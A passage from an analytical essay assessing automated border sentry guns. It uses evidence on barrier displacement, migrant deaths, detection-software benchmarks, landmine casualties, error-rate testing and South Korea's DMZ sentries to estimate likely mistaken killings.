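Perry and colleagues studied attacks around the same barrier, using the Israel Security Agency's records of 17,706 attacks by Palestinians from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. Most of the barrier is a fence with sensors, backed by ditches, patrol roads and checkpoints. Its first section began operating in early 2003, and nearly 500 kilometres were in operation by the end of 2009. The researchers compared quarterly attacks and deaths before construction began with those in later quarters, allowing for how much of the barrier was in use.

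Suicide bombings in Israel had become rare by early 2005, when the barrier was half finished, and fell to zero in the last years of the study. Deaths from all attacks also dropped steeply. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The researchers estimate that quarterly deaths fell by 54 as soon as construction began, although the average before then had been only 17. Deaths could fall by more than the earlier average because construction began near the peak of the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, but attacks might have subsided from that peak anyway. The researchers' long-term coefficients imply a fall of 185 deaths a quarter, which is impossible from an average of 17, so that figure is not usable.

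The exception to the overall decline was the segment that includes Jerusalem, where attacks increased in the long term. Before the barrier, this segment had about 61 of the 89 attacks per quarter on the Israeli side, or two-thirds. Perry and colleagues suggest that the increase was partly due to gaps in the barrier and to the roughly 250,000 Palestinians in and around the city who could move freely across it. The barrier had almost no long-term effect on the number of attacks when this segment is included, but a large reduction appears when it is left out.

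The researchers tested for displacement by checking whether attacks rose in neighbouring segments when construction began in one segment, and found no increase. Their most direct test used the southernmost segment, where Israel had built nothing. But that segment had averaged fewer than three attacks a quarter to begin with, which suggests it was never an attractive alternative. An early account from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes attackers travelling many kilometres to reach unfinished parts of the fence. A handful of such cases could easily go undetected in quarterly totals.

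Attacks on Israelis also fell on the Palestinian side of the barrier, by about as much as in Israel. Perry and colleagues interpret this as an unusually strong diffusion of benefits. They suggest that the barrier demoralized the attackers and put them under constant pressure from the security forces. But something unrelated to the barrier could also have reduced attacks on both sides. The Washington Institute mentions one candidate, Israel's operations against the groups' leaders and bomb-makers. Perry and colleagues respond that attacks fell well before the truce of February 2005. The security agency also let them see its classified records, in which the number of specific and immediate threats had hardly changed. If those records are reliable, the attackers still wanted to attack but were finding it harder. Perry and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the fence's effect from that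 of the patrols, checkpoints and raids that came with it.

Nanes and Bachus (2021), in *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict*, avoided the problem of the uprising's peak by comparing days. Israel sometimes closes the barrier's checkpoints, which briefly makes crossing harder. It often does this because it expects an attack, so simply comparing open and closed days would be misleading. Nanes and Bachus therefore used Israeli holidays, when closures are common whatever the level of threat. In their data for 2000 to 2017, a closure reduced the chance of at least one attack that day by about 10.7 percentage points. When the checkpoints were open, an attack was most likely right after a closure, which suggests that some attackers had just waited.

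This design assumes that holidays affect attacks almost entirely through the checkpoints, but holidays also change where crowds gather and how many police are on duty. Attackers can also wait out a closure of a few days more easily than a permanent barrier, so the results may overstate how much such a barrier would lead them to delay attacks.

Nanes and Bachus also found that knives, cars and petrol bombs made up a larger share of attacks during closures, and that attacks happened in different places. That share can rise even if the number of attacks with these weapons does not. If closures prevent 3 of 5 shootings and leave 5 stabbings unchanged, the share of stabbings rises from 50 to 71 per cent, although nobody has switched from a gun to a knife. An assessor would need the number of attacks with each weapon to know how many people had switched.

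The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An attack delayed by a week usually falls in the same quarter, so Perry and colleagues' quarterly data could not have shown the delays that Nanes and Bachus found. Perry and colleagues also report a change of method, with more petrol bombs and stabbings around Jerusalem. They call this adaptation because they think different people were responsible, rather than the groups behind the suicide bombings simply changing weapons.

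For T, a change in the weapons attackers use may matter more than a change in the number of attacks. From 2002 to 2006, suicide bombings made up less than 5 per cent of attacks in Israel but caused more than half of the deaths. The average suicide bombing therefore killed at least 19 times as many people as the average of all other attacks. If a barrier led attackers to replace every bombing with a stabbing, it would save many lives even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

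Border fortification may also have changed how rebels fought in Iraq. *The Fortification Dilemma* (2024) presents evidence of this from declassified records of the war. Rebels with foreign supplies could mount conventional attacks, and they could victimize civilians because they didn't depend on local support. After fortifications cut off those supplies, the rebels needed that support, so they made more irregular attacks and sought better relations with civilians.

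Barriers may also change the people who live beside them. King's College London's *Measures designed to counter violence may end up having opposite effect* describes research by Cavatorta and Groom, who gathered data from people in areas affected by the West Bank barrier. They found that anger at the barrier had made people more impatient and more willing to take risks. Such people would be harder to deter, although the finding is about attitudes, not attacks.

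### Why comparisons across countries disagree

Avdan and Gelpi (2017) compared borders around the world and found that fences reduce international terrorism. The University of Kansas announcement, *Border fences reduce risk of transnational terrorist attacks, other effects unclear*, reports that the yearly probability of an attack falls by 13 per cent, and a fuller version on Newswise adds that the relative risk falls by at least 67 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the first means 13 percentage points, for example a fall from 19 per cent a year to 6. Avdan thought fences probably worked partly by denying attackers access, but noted that some groups had responded by inspiring people already inside the country or by using legal immigration.

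Reverse causation makes such comparisons difficult. Governments tend to fence the borders they are worried about, so fenced borders may have more attacks even if the fences work. Comparisons can also overstate a fence's effect. If a government builds a fence after an exceptional wave of violence, the return to normal will look like a result of the fence. A state that can afford a long fence can probably also afford better police, who may account for some of the reduction in attacks.

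Carter and Ying (2021), in *The Gravity of Transnational Terrorism*, tried to remove some of these distortions with a model that economists use for trade. The model explains the number of attacks flowing from one country to another by the characteristics of each country and the links between them. Carter and Ying's version filters out everything that changes within a single country from year to year, such as a civil war or a larger police budget. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Avdan and Rosenberg, reports that walls do little to reduce terrorism under this approach. But filtering out national conditions does not by itself account for a quarrel between two neighbours that leads to both attacks and a fence.

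Terrain and patrols may explain more of the disagreement. Linebarger and Braithwaite (2020), in *Do walls work?*, found that barriers limited the spread of militant activity between neighbouring countries only where a state could realistically watch and police the border. Rough ground and poor roads make patrols difficult, and militants prefer to operate in such places. An average over all borders therefore depends on how many of the fences in the sample are patrolled by soldiers and how many are in mountains that patrols struggle to reach.

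Comparing countries in pairs can also miss the movement of a group that has bases in several countries. If a fence between countries A and B sends the group into C, the A–B border looks safer while C becomes more dangerous. *Assessing border walls' varied impacts on terrorist group diffusion* (Rosenberg and Avdan, 2025) followed 63 extremist organizations through such networks of countries from 1970 to 2017. Walls generally slowed the organizations' spread, but the effect varied greatly between groups.

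These researchers measured different outcomes. For example, a fence might stop a group from setting up in a neighbouring country without changing the number of attacks there, because local sympathizers carry them out. None of the outcomes is a death count, so an assessor cannot take T directly from any of them. The research is more useful for working out which group the weapon is meant to stop, whether that group has another way in, and who will patrol the line.

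### Refugees

Walls may have even less effect on people fleeing violence. *Where there's a will, there's a way* (Avdan, Rosenberg and Gelpi, 2025; first published December 2023) found no detectable effect of border fences on refugee flows between countries. The journal's abstract gives the study period as 1970 to 2017, while a Cato Institute summary gives it as 1970 to 2015. The researchers used several methods, including a test of whether any effect was too small to matter. They acknowledge that walls may have had an effect their methods could not detect.

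Schon and Leblang (2021), in *Why Physical Barriers Backfire*, concluded that barriers increase refugee flows. Because refugee flows may also lead states to build barriers, they used geographical features of borders to predict where barriers would stand. They argue that many migrants used to cross for temporary work and then go home. Once a barrier makes it hard to come back, these migrants stay, and some apply for asylum. The official number of refugees can then rise because people already in the country have changed their legal status.

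R could still be nonzero under either result, because a national total can stay the same while thousands of people move from a fenced road to a desert or a sea crossing. The formula also depends on how dangerous the new route is.

### Deadlier routes

The best-studied shift to more dangerous routes is at the US-Mexico border, where since 1994 the United States has concentrated enforcement on the easier crossings to deter migrants. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024), a working paper, maps migrant deaths in southern Arizona and shows that they increased substantially after the Secure Fence Act, the law under which the government built new border walls. Enforcement has also changed where and how people die, according to Social Science Space (2025). It reports a surge in deaths in South Texas over the past decade, a more recent surge in New Mexico, and more deaths and injuries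 from falls as the wall has become higher.

Deaths on a route can rise because more people use it, so an assessor needs a death rate to judge whether the route has become more dangerous. UC Davis Global Migration Center's *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis* approximates this rate for the Border Patrol's Tucson sector in Arizona by the number of bodies found per 10,000 arrests. The rate generally rose over time because crossings fell while the number of deaths stayed roughly flat. In an invented example, 150 bodies and 300,000 arrests give a rate of 5 per 10,000. If arrests fall to 100,000 but just as many bodies are found, the rate triples to 15.

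That is good evidence that fewer crossings need not mean fewer deaths, but weaker evidence that enforcement caused the change. The correlation between the number of agents and the number of deaths was only 0.26, and more agents may simply find more of the bodies. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crossings. If patrols catch half of those who cross, the death rate per crossing is half the rate per arrest. If they start catching a smaller share, the death rate per arrest rises even though the desert is no more dangerous.

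According to the Binational Migration Institute (2024), nobody systematically records migrant deaths along the whole border, and the Border Patrol's annual figures are routinely lower than those of local medical examiners and coroners. The Catholic magazine America (2024) cites the International Organization for Migration's figure of at least 5,405 people dead or missing in the US southwest between 2014 and August 2024. An estimate of s, the death rate on the alternative route, will probably be too low if it relies only on recovered bodies.

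Recent figures show why an estimate needs counts of both deaths and crossings. Mexico's foreign ministry counted 181 Mexicans who died crossing into the United States in the first four months of 2025. NewsNation's *Mexico says migrant deaths have doubled since Trump took office* (2025) gives 81 for the same months of 2024, while Latin Times (2025) gives 91. Deaths roughly doubled on either figure, and so would the death rate if crossings had stayed the same. If crossings fell, the rate rose by more. Experts cited by Latin Times blame harsher enforcement for pushing people onto remote routes, but these counts cannot separate that effect from other causes.

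Tighter borders can also kill people who are not crossing, and E should include their deaths. Getmansky and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Laughlin (2018), who estimated that American border fences caused at least 2,000 additional deaths near smuggling routes. UC Davis describes newer research on a related mechanism, in which people who can no longer cross alone have to pay smugglers, and criminal groups fight over the income.

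### Applying this evidence to automated fire

All of these studies measure the effects of fences, walls, checkpoints and patrols rather than automated fire, so their percentages are not a sound basis for estimating displacement by a sentry gun. An assessor can reasonably reuse their methods for detecting displacement, and their general lesson that people who have another route or method often use it. Nobody knows how many would do so when facing a gun, because the fear of being shot could keep people at home or send more of them out to sea.

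Some of the benefits of a barrier may not carry over to automated guns either. Perry and colleagues attribute part of the West Bank barrier's success to the way it helped soldiers and intelligence officers. Attackers needed more accomplices to find a way round, their extra communications exposed them, and interrogators learned from those whom the security forces caught. Interrogators could not question an intruder whom a gun had killed. Supporters of automated guns could reply that the guns would provide the constant watch that Linebarger and Braithwaite found missing in rough country. That is plausible, but hills also block a sensor's view, and repair crews need roads as much as patrols do.

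Without displacement figures for automated fire, it is sensible to try a range. In the earlier example, the automated line prevented all 5 deaths a year from raids and broke even with human guards at 30 attempts. If the raiders move to a neighbouring stretch and kill 3 people there, the break-even point falls to 15 attempts. If they kill 5 there, it falls to 5 attempts. A proposal that succeeds only when displacement is zero needs specific evidence that the raiders have nowhere else to go.

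## Estimating how many people would be killed by mistake

Even where raiders have nowhere else to go, a gun saves lives only if it shoots raiders rather than the other people near the border. Unintended killings affect two terms in the formula. Killing a refugee mistaken for a raider raises q, the share of crossing attempts that end in death, while killing a shepherd or a repairman adds to E, the deaths among people who were not crossing. To estimate either term, an assessor needs to know how many harmless people will come within range, how often the gun will fire at them and how many of those it hits will die.

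### Five kinds of error

The least deadly error is firing at something that is not a person, as the SM-70 did when birds or snow disturbed its wires. Better sensors reduce this error more than others, because a deer differs from a person in shape, heat and movement. A bullet fired at a deer can still hit somebody standing behind it.

Mistaking a civilian for an attacker is harder to prevent, because people with opposite intentions can look identical on camera. A sharper picture may show that a man is carrying a fishing rod and not a rifle, but a hunter carries a real rifle, and an unarmed man may be scouting for a raid. A guard who judges correctly often knows something that isn't in the picture. He may have shouted a question and heard the answer, or he may know that this shepherd comes by every evening. Engineers could give software some of this information too, but a better sensor would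 not supply it.

A gun may also fail to recognise that someone is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that the critics' objection about subtle cues covers these cases too. Better sensors would help with some cues, such as raised hands, but less with a man lying still in the grass, who may be wounded or waiting in ambush. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that a person's status depends heavily on context and can change quickly.

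Better cameras do little to stop a gun firing at its own side, because soldiers of both armies have the same shape and temperature. The gun can tell them apart only if its own soldiers carry radio tags or it has an up-to-date record of where patrols are. If it fires at anyone without a working tag, it can kill a guard whose tag has a flat battery. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead tagging every hand-held weapon and protecting anyone without a tag. The gun would then not fire at someone whose tag was broken. But the scheme depends on all countries, including the enemy, tagging their weapons.

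Finally, a gun may fire after the situation has changed. An attacker may throw away his rifle in the second before the shot, which a sensor could detect if the software kept checking. The two sides may also have agreed to a ceasefire an hour earlier. No sensor at the border can detect a ceasefire, so somebody has to remember to send an order to switch the gun off, and the order has to reach it.

Failing to fire at a real attacker is the opposite mistake, and it adds to T, the deaths caused by attackers who get through. The two mistakes are linked because detection software usually gives each possible target a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also more harmless people and deer. A maker can therefore achieve almost any detection rate by accepting enough false alarms, so an assessor should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm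 rate at the same threshold.

### Who is in front of the gun

Suppose a gun shoots 95 per cent of the attackers it detects and 5 per cent of the other people it detects. On a busy stretch of border it detects 1,000 people a year, of whom 10 are attackers, so the base rate is 1 per cent. On average the gun shoots 9.5 attackers (10 × 0.95) and 49.5 other people (990 × 0.05) a year. Of the 59 people it shoots, 84 per cent are not attackers.

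The same gun would perform very differently on a quiet stretch of border where, again using invented figures, it detects 20 people and 15 of them are attackers.

| Stretch | Rule | Attackers shot | Others shot | Share of those shot who are not attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy: 10 attackers, 990 others | Fires at 95% of attackers, 5% of others | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Busy: 10 attackers, 990 others | Fires at everyone | 10 | 990 | 99% |
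| Quiet: 15 attackers, 5 others | Fires at 95% of attackers, 5% of others | 14.25 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Quiet: 15 attackers, 5 others | Fires at everyone | 15 | 5 | 25% |

The share of people shot who are harmless depends more on who is present than on the accuracy figure a manufacturer quotes. That share is lower for a gun that fires at everyone on the quiet stretch than for the more careful gun on the busy one. To bring it down to 2 per cent on the busy stretch, engineers would have to cut the gun's error rate from 1 harmless person in 20 to about 1 in 6,000.

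The accuracy figure can be misleading even when it is true. The gun on the busy stretch decides correctly for 950 of every 1,000 people, so its maker can call it 95 per cent accurate. A gun that never fired would decide correctly for 990 of them, or 99 per cent.

The formula uses the number of mistaken deaths, not the share of people shot who are not attackers. If half of the 49.5 harmless people die, there are about 25 mistaken deaths a year. In the earlier example, the automated line could cause only 6 deaths at the border before its total equalled that of the guards. The share can also rise without any more mistakes, simply because deterrence works. If 14 of the 15 attackers on the quiet stretch are deterred, the gun shoots 0.95 attackers and still 0.25 others, so the share who are not attackers rises from 2 to 21 per cent.

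An assessor should also ask whether an error rate is per person or per detection. If a gun has a 5 per cent chance of shooting a shepherd each time he walks past, and he walks past daily, it has a 79 per cent chance of shooting him within 30 days. That assumes the errors on different days are independent, which is unlikely, because a long stick that looks like a rifle one day will look like one the next. The gun may well shoot a shepherd with such a stick on the first day, while a shepherd without one might be safe for years.

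### Darkness, bad weather and unfamiliar ground

Published tests mostly measure whether software finds people, so they are more useful for estimating missed attackers than mistaken killings. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detection programs on aerial photographs from two collections used to develop search-and-rescue systems. They altered the photographs to imitate nine conditions at three strengths, and kept each program's threshold fixed, as it would be on a real mission. The table shows the share of people the programs found in clear pictures and under the strongest version of five conditions.

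| Condition | Wilderness photographed from high altitude | Staged rescues filmed from lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Glare from water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Dim dusk | 0% | 0% |

The smoke test is the closest to fog, since it simulates light scattering in a grey haze. The "dim dusk" pictures had about a twentieth of the original light. One of the programs was also tested on 300 real photographs taken at dusk or at night, and found 2 of the 759 people in them. The two authors, who list an American high school as their affiliation, note that these photographs showed city streets unlike the scenes the program was trained on, so darkness may not be the only cause. Training the program on artificially darkened pictures improved its results on other darkened pictures, but it still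 found only 4 people in the real photographs.

The rain results differ so much largely because Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the length of the raindrop streaks to the size of the picture, which made the streaks much longer relative to the people in the larger photographs. A result for one camera may therefore be of little use in predicting the result for another.

Most of these conditions made the programs miss people but did not add false detections. The exception was glare, which raised one program's false detections in the lower-altitude pictures from 33 to 655, almost as many as its correct ones. A gun that fired at every detection would have fired nearly half its shots at false targets, endangering anyone nearby. Missed detections can also lead to mistaken killings, because a gun may detect a raider but not the child beside him. Nothing on the screen would warn an operator, because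 the software shows no detections whether it has missed everyone or the field is empty.

These tests used ordinary cameras pointed down from the air. A sentry gun is aimed across the ground and may have a thermal camera, which does not need daylight, so a score of zero at dusk doesn't mean such a gun would be blind. Hinck and colleagues list limited resolution and interference from other heat sources as weaknesses of thermal cameras.

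*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available programs in conditions closer to those a border sentry would face. The programs had to find people and vehicles in 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees that partly hid the targets. The researchers scored them by average precision, which rises when software finds more of the targets and raises fewer false alarms. The best program scored 29.3 out of 100. Retraining it on civilian drone pictures improved its score on images taken from the air but cut its score at ground level from 29.7 to 21.9. The researchers concluded that software still needs training on the kind of scene where it will work.

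The low scores exaggerate the problem in some respects. The programs lost marks for leaving a tank's barrel outside the box they drew around it, which would hardly matter to a gunner. They also did much better with people who appeared large in the picture. A maker who trains the software on images of the actual border and limits the gun to short range should therefore get better results. But at the 3 kilometres that DoDaam advertises for its turret, a person may take up very few pixels. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recordings also included camouflage, but the published scores are split only by viewpoint and target size, so they don't show how well camouflage hides a person.

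Detecting an object and recognising what kind of object it is are separate tasks, and most recent military work on recognition concerns vehicles. Alblas and colleagues tested one program on three videos from Ukraine. It identified the type of vehicle correctly 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third. A manufacturer that had tested it only on the first two videos could have truthfully reported an accuracy above 80 per cent.

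Training can raise the software's advertised accuracy while making it worse in snow. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), one form of retraining raised accuracy on clear pictures from 56 to 88 per cent, but a score for how well accuracy held up as simulated snow covered the vehicle fell from 54 to 36. A more thorough form of retraining lowered that score less, to 44.5. Vehicles are also easier to classify than people, because a tank can be recognised by its appearance, while a raider may look just like a refugee. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would still have to judge whether a person or vehicle their programs found was a threat.

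### Surrender and the missing field record

No comparable measurements seem to exist for surrender. Hinck and colleagues propose collecting online drone footage of wounded and surrendering soldiers, labelling it, and training software to recognise their postures. The software could then stop the attack or ask an operator to confirm it. They had not built the collection or tested any such software. They also specify that the software must distinguish wounded soldiers from those lying in ambush, but posture is least informative in that case.

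How much this gap matters depends partly on how one classifies the gun. The ethical study *Twenty Seconds to Comply* asks whether autonomous systems are better classed as weapons or as platforms, the military term for things that carry weapons, such as ships and aircraft. People expect a sentry, but not an artillery shell, to accept a surrender. A gun that guards a border for years and encounters people one at a time does a sentry's job, so it seems fair to hold it to the same standard.

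Armed sentry guns also seem to have no public field record. An assessor would want to know how many people a gun detected in a year, how many of them it classed as hostile, and who those people turned out to be. Without such figures for the guns in South Korea or anywhere else, nobody outside the armies and manufacturers can check how often the guns mistake a farmer for a soldier or aim at their own patrols. An error rate measured on a test range is only a prediction of the error rate at the border.

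### The record of landmines

Landmines provide the largest body of evidence on weapons that go off regardless of who triggers them. An ordinary anti-personnel mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, so it behaves like the gun in the table that fires at everyone, and the civilian share of its victims depends on who walks where it is laid.

The latest *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025. About 84 per cent were civilians (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026), and children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026). The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which were not designed to be triggered by their victims. But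 many mine casualties go unrecorded, and the campaign's experts say the true number is probably higher (Süddeutsche Zeitung, *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr*, 2026).

The civilian share was higher the year before, at 90 per cent of the 6,279 casualties counted by Landmine Monitor (2025). If the percentages apply to all casualties, the number of civilians rose from about 5,650 to 5,820, and the number of other people from about 630 to 1,110. The civilian share fell because explosives killed or injured many more people who were not civilians, not because mines had become more discriminating.

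Syria shows the danger of weapons that stay active after the situation has changed. Casualties there rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as refugees returning after the fall of the Assad government walked through minefields left from a war that had largely ended.

Greece mined its border with Turkey along the Evros river in the 1970s because it feared a Turkish attack. The Independent reported that the army claimed to have fenced the minefields and put up phosphorescent warning signs in Greek and English, but that many migrants were still prepared to cross them. Some may not have been able to read either language. Landmine Monitor identified at least 109 mine casualties in Greece between 1999 and 2016, including 66 deaths. The vast majority of the casualties were migrants and asylum seekers entering through border areas. No Turkish army was crossing in those years, so the base rate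 of attackers was zero, and anyone hit by even a very accurate weapon would have been hit by mistake.

The chance that a casualty dies is also hard to estimate from Greece's figures. In the count above, 61 per cent of casualties died, compared with about 18 per cent on the inner German border. But that count includes only 43 injured people, while the head of the Greek clearance battalion reported some 187 injured foreigners between 1995 and early 2007. With 187 injured and 66 dead, the share who died would be about a quarter, although the two figures cover different periods. Between 1954 and 2007, mines also killed at least 31 people who were clearing them, and E should include such deaths.

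How far this record applies to a sentry gun depends on the gun's rule for firing. If it fires at every human shape, it is no better than a mine at distinguishing attackers from harmless people. If it really fires at 95 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of others, it should do much better. Suppose 840 of 1,000 people are harmless, the same share as among the casualties of 2025. The gun would shoot 152 attackers and 42 others, so 22 per cent of those it shot would be harmless, rather than 84 per cent. This is a serious argument for guns over mines, but it needs evidence that the 5 per cent rate holds outside the test range.

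Guns have other advantages over mines. They can give a warning, their owners can switch them off, and they stop working without power or ammunition, so they should not go on killing for decades. Children might also make up a smaller share of their victims, because children sometimes mistake explosives for toys and pick them up. But a mine harms only people close to it, while a gun covers far more ground. A gun can also fire repeatedly, so it could kill a whole family that might have set off only one mine, or none.

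The ICRC accepts that armies could in theory use mines lawfully but says that in reality they overwhelmingly do not, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people for the same reason. Better sensors do not resolve this concern about how armies behave, because an army that lays mines where farmers work might also choose careless settings for a gun.

Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, but on some borders mines are a realistic alternative to automated guns. Poland has left the treaty and intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Polish officials have said it might lay them along its borders, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If a state would otherwise lay mines, a gun that its operators can switch off may well kill fewer people by mistake, even if its error rate would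 be unacceptable in a human guard.

### What testing can show

Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can test image-recognition software on every scene it might encounter. The same is true of an automated gun, so testers have to generalise from a sample. Suppose 300 harmless people walk past an unloaded gun and it never triggers. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 in 100. The trials therefore give reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that.

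By the same reasoning, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n after n trials without an error. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

At an error rate of 1 in 100, the gun would shoot about 10 of the 990 harmless people on the busy stretch each year. To show that it would probably shoot fewer than one a year, testers would need about 3,000 trials with no errors. To support a claim of 1 error in 10,000, they would need 30,000.

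Rejecting a bad gun takes far fewer trials. If the gun would have fired at 3 of the first 20 people, its true error rate is almost certainly above 1 in 100, because a gun with that rate would make at least 3 errors in only about 1 in 1,000 such tests.

The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the same ten soldiers each walk past 30 times on a dry afternoon, the evidence is much closer to that from 10 independent trials than from 300. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which is why Vinaykumar and Kamasani took care not to split related frames between training and testing. Error-free trials in June are weak evidence of how the system will perform in January, and a software update can invalidate earlier results.

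Each kind of error needs its own trials as well. A gun that never fires at someone walking past with a rake may still fire at a man crawling with a broken leg. Suppose the tests cover surrender, injury and ordinary civilian behaviour, each in four kinds of weather. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100 for every combination would take a total of 3,600 trials without an error.

Even a very large test with actors cannot show whether an automated gun can recognise intent. The testers decide who plays an attacker, and they will probably give him a rifle or a uniform. The gun can then pass by recognising the rifle or uniform, so its score would not predict how it treats a hunter, or a raider who has hidden his weapon.

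A better test would be to run the sensors and software on the actual border for a year without ammunition, and have guards identify each person the gun would have shot. The trial would provide an error rate under local conditions and, more importantly, a count of the harmless people who come within range. Guards won't be able to identify everyone, and the count may be too high for later years because some harmless people may stay away once the gun is loaded. The results would still be a much better basis for estimating mistaken deaths than an accuracy figure from somewhere else.

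## Testing the claim that nobody innocent enters the zone: the Korean demilitarized zone

A gun's error rate hardly matters if no harmless person ever comes within range, and supporters of automated sentries say this is true of the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The zone is about 4 kilometres wide, and the Military Demarcation Line, which has divided the two sides since the 1953 armistice, runs down the middle. Velez-Green calls the zone a controlled environment, meaning that civilians cannot get in and the army can presume that anyone inside is hostile.

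### The SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean arms maker, developed the SGR-A1 to take over guard duty from soldiers. The robot has low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that picks out human patterns. According to Velez-Green, it can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can call out a warning and recognise surrender, for example when someone drops his weapon and raises his hands. If he doesn't surrender, it can fire a light machine gun at him from up to 800 metres away.

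Sources disagree about where the robot was used. Samsung had prototypes by 2006, and Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that the army had reportedly tested the robot in the zone in 2010 and had several in operation. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states that the army never fielded it there because the armistice forbids weapons in the zone. According to the survey, the army tried the robot in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. The armistice explanation is weak, since both Koreas have kept guard posts inside the zone for decades. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) also dates South Korea's first unmanned guard towers to about 2010. Velez-Green and SIPRI could both be partly right if the robots stood on the fence just outside the zone's southern edge.

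Nobody has settled whether the SGR-A1 could fire without human approval. In 2007 the leader of Samsung's team said that a human, "not the robot", should make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to make that decision, but an engineer could say the same about a robot that cannot fire by itself. A California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research is better evidence that it could, because it describes an autonomous mode. Several news organisations have also reported one, though they may have relied on each other. Samsung said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and its spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Velez-Green points out that the company could hardly have admitted otherwise after so much bad press, so its denial is weak evidence, though this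 doesn't show that the robots could fire automatically. SIPRI agrees with Samsung and reports that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

DoDaam added a human lock to the Super aEgis II because customers were reportedly worried about a gun that fired by itself. With the lock on, according to SIPRI, the operator has to enter a password and give a manual command before the gun can shoot. The gun still has a supervised mode and an unsupervised one, but the company said that every customer had chosen the mode with a human in the loop.

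SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the gun's customers and says they used it to guard air bases and other infrastructure. StrategyPage (2020), a less reliable source, reports that South Korea's army had bought most of the guns for the demilitarized zone. The army might have bought them after SIPRI's survey, but Korea is still not a proven example of automated guns in service.

### Fewer soldiers and more sensors

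South Korea's interest in automation is growing because it is running out of conscripts. Its armed forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in mid-2025, according to *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (Spider's Web, 2026), from the Polish technology press. In April 2026 the defence minister announced that the army would cut troops at frontline guard posts from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and rely more on AI-based surveillance. Yun (2026), in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*, reports that critics doubt whether technology can make up for the missing soldiers. UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*, relaying the Korea Herald, adds that the first specialised guard units should start work in October 2027 and an AI system for managing border operations should be ready by 2033.

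These plans would automate surveillance but not shooting. Spider's Web reports that people will still make the most important decisions, and warns that the software may mistake animals for people or work badly in rain and fog. The army's chief of staff has also proposed using robots and drones for dangerous missions inside the zone, but Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, notes that the machines could accidentally cross the demarcation line.

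The cut changes what an automated gun in Korea should be compared with. By 2040 the alternative will be a few thousand guards with good sensors instead of 22,000 soldiers on watch. Fewer guards could mean fewer people to approve shots, which strengthens the case for automated fire. But if the new sensors work as planned, they will already provide the tireless watch that supporters expect from a robot.

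### Velez-Green's argument

Velez-Green argues that a tireless defence deters attack by lowering the attacker's hope of winning, and he applies this argument to Korea. South Korea's guards are stretched along 250 kilometres of border, with Seoul only 35 miles to the south, and in an invasion they would have to hold the line until reinforcements arrived. A gun with a human on the loop would not have to wait for approval to fire. He concludes that it raises North Korea's risk of failure more than soldiers alone or a gun that needs approval would, and so makes war less likely.

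He concedes that the sensors cannot tell a civilian from a soldier and says Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. He accepts this because the zone is so heavily fortified that "there are no civilians in it", and most refugees go around it through China, Laos and Thailand. He rejects such guns on the US-Mexico border because that premise does not hold there. As a further safeguard, an operator could disable a gun that shot the wrong person by sending a signal or using a switch on the gun.

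Velez-Green admits that the operator would probably be too late to save the first victims. That is a serious weakness in Korea, where recent defectors have come one at a time, so switching off the gun after the first death would save nobody.

The claim that the gun deters invasion and the claim that it endangers no innocent people need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. The gun might deter an invasion and still kill defectors, or it might fail to deter anyone even if the zone is empty and no civilians are at risk.

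### Who has crossed

There are civilians in the zone. South Korean farmers live in Daeseong-dong, a village in its southern half, and tourists have visited the Joint Security Area, where the two sides meet. An army is unlikely to aim an automated gun at either place, so Velez-Green's claim is better read as applying to the stretches the guns would cover.

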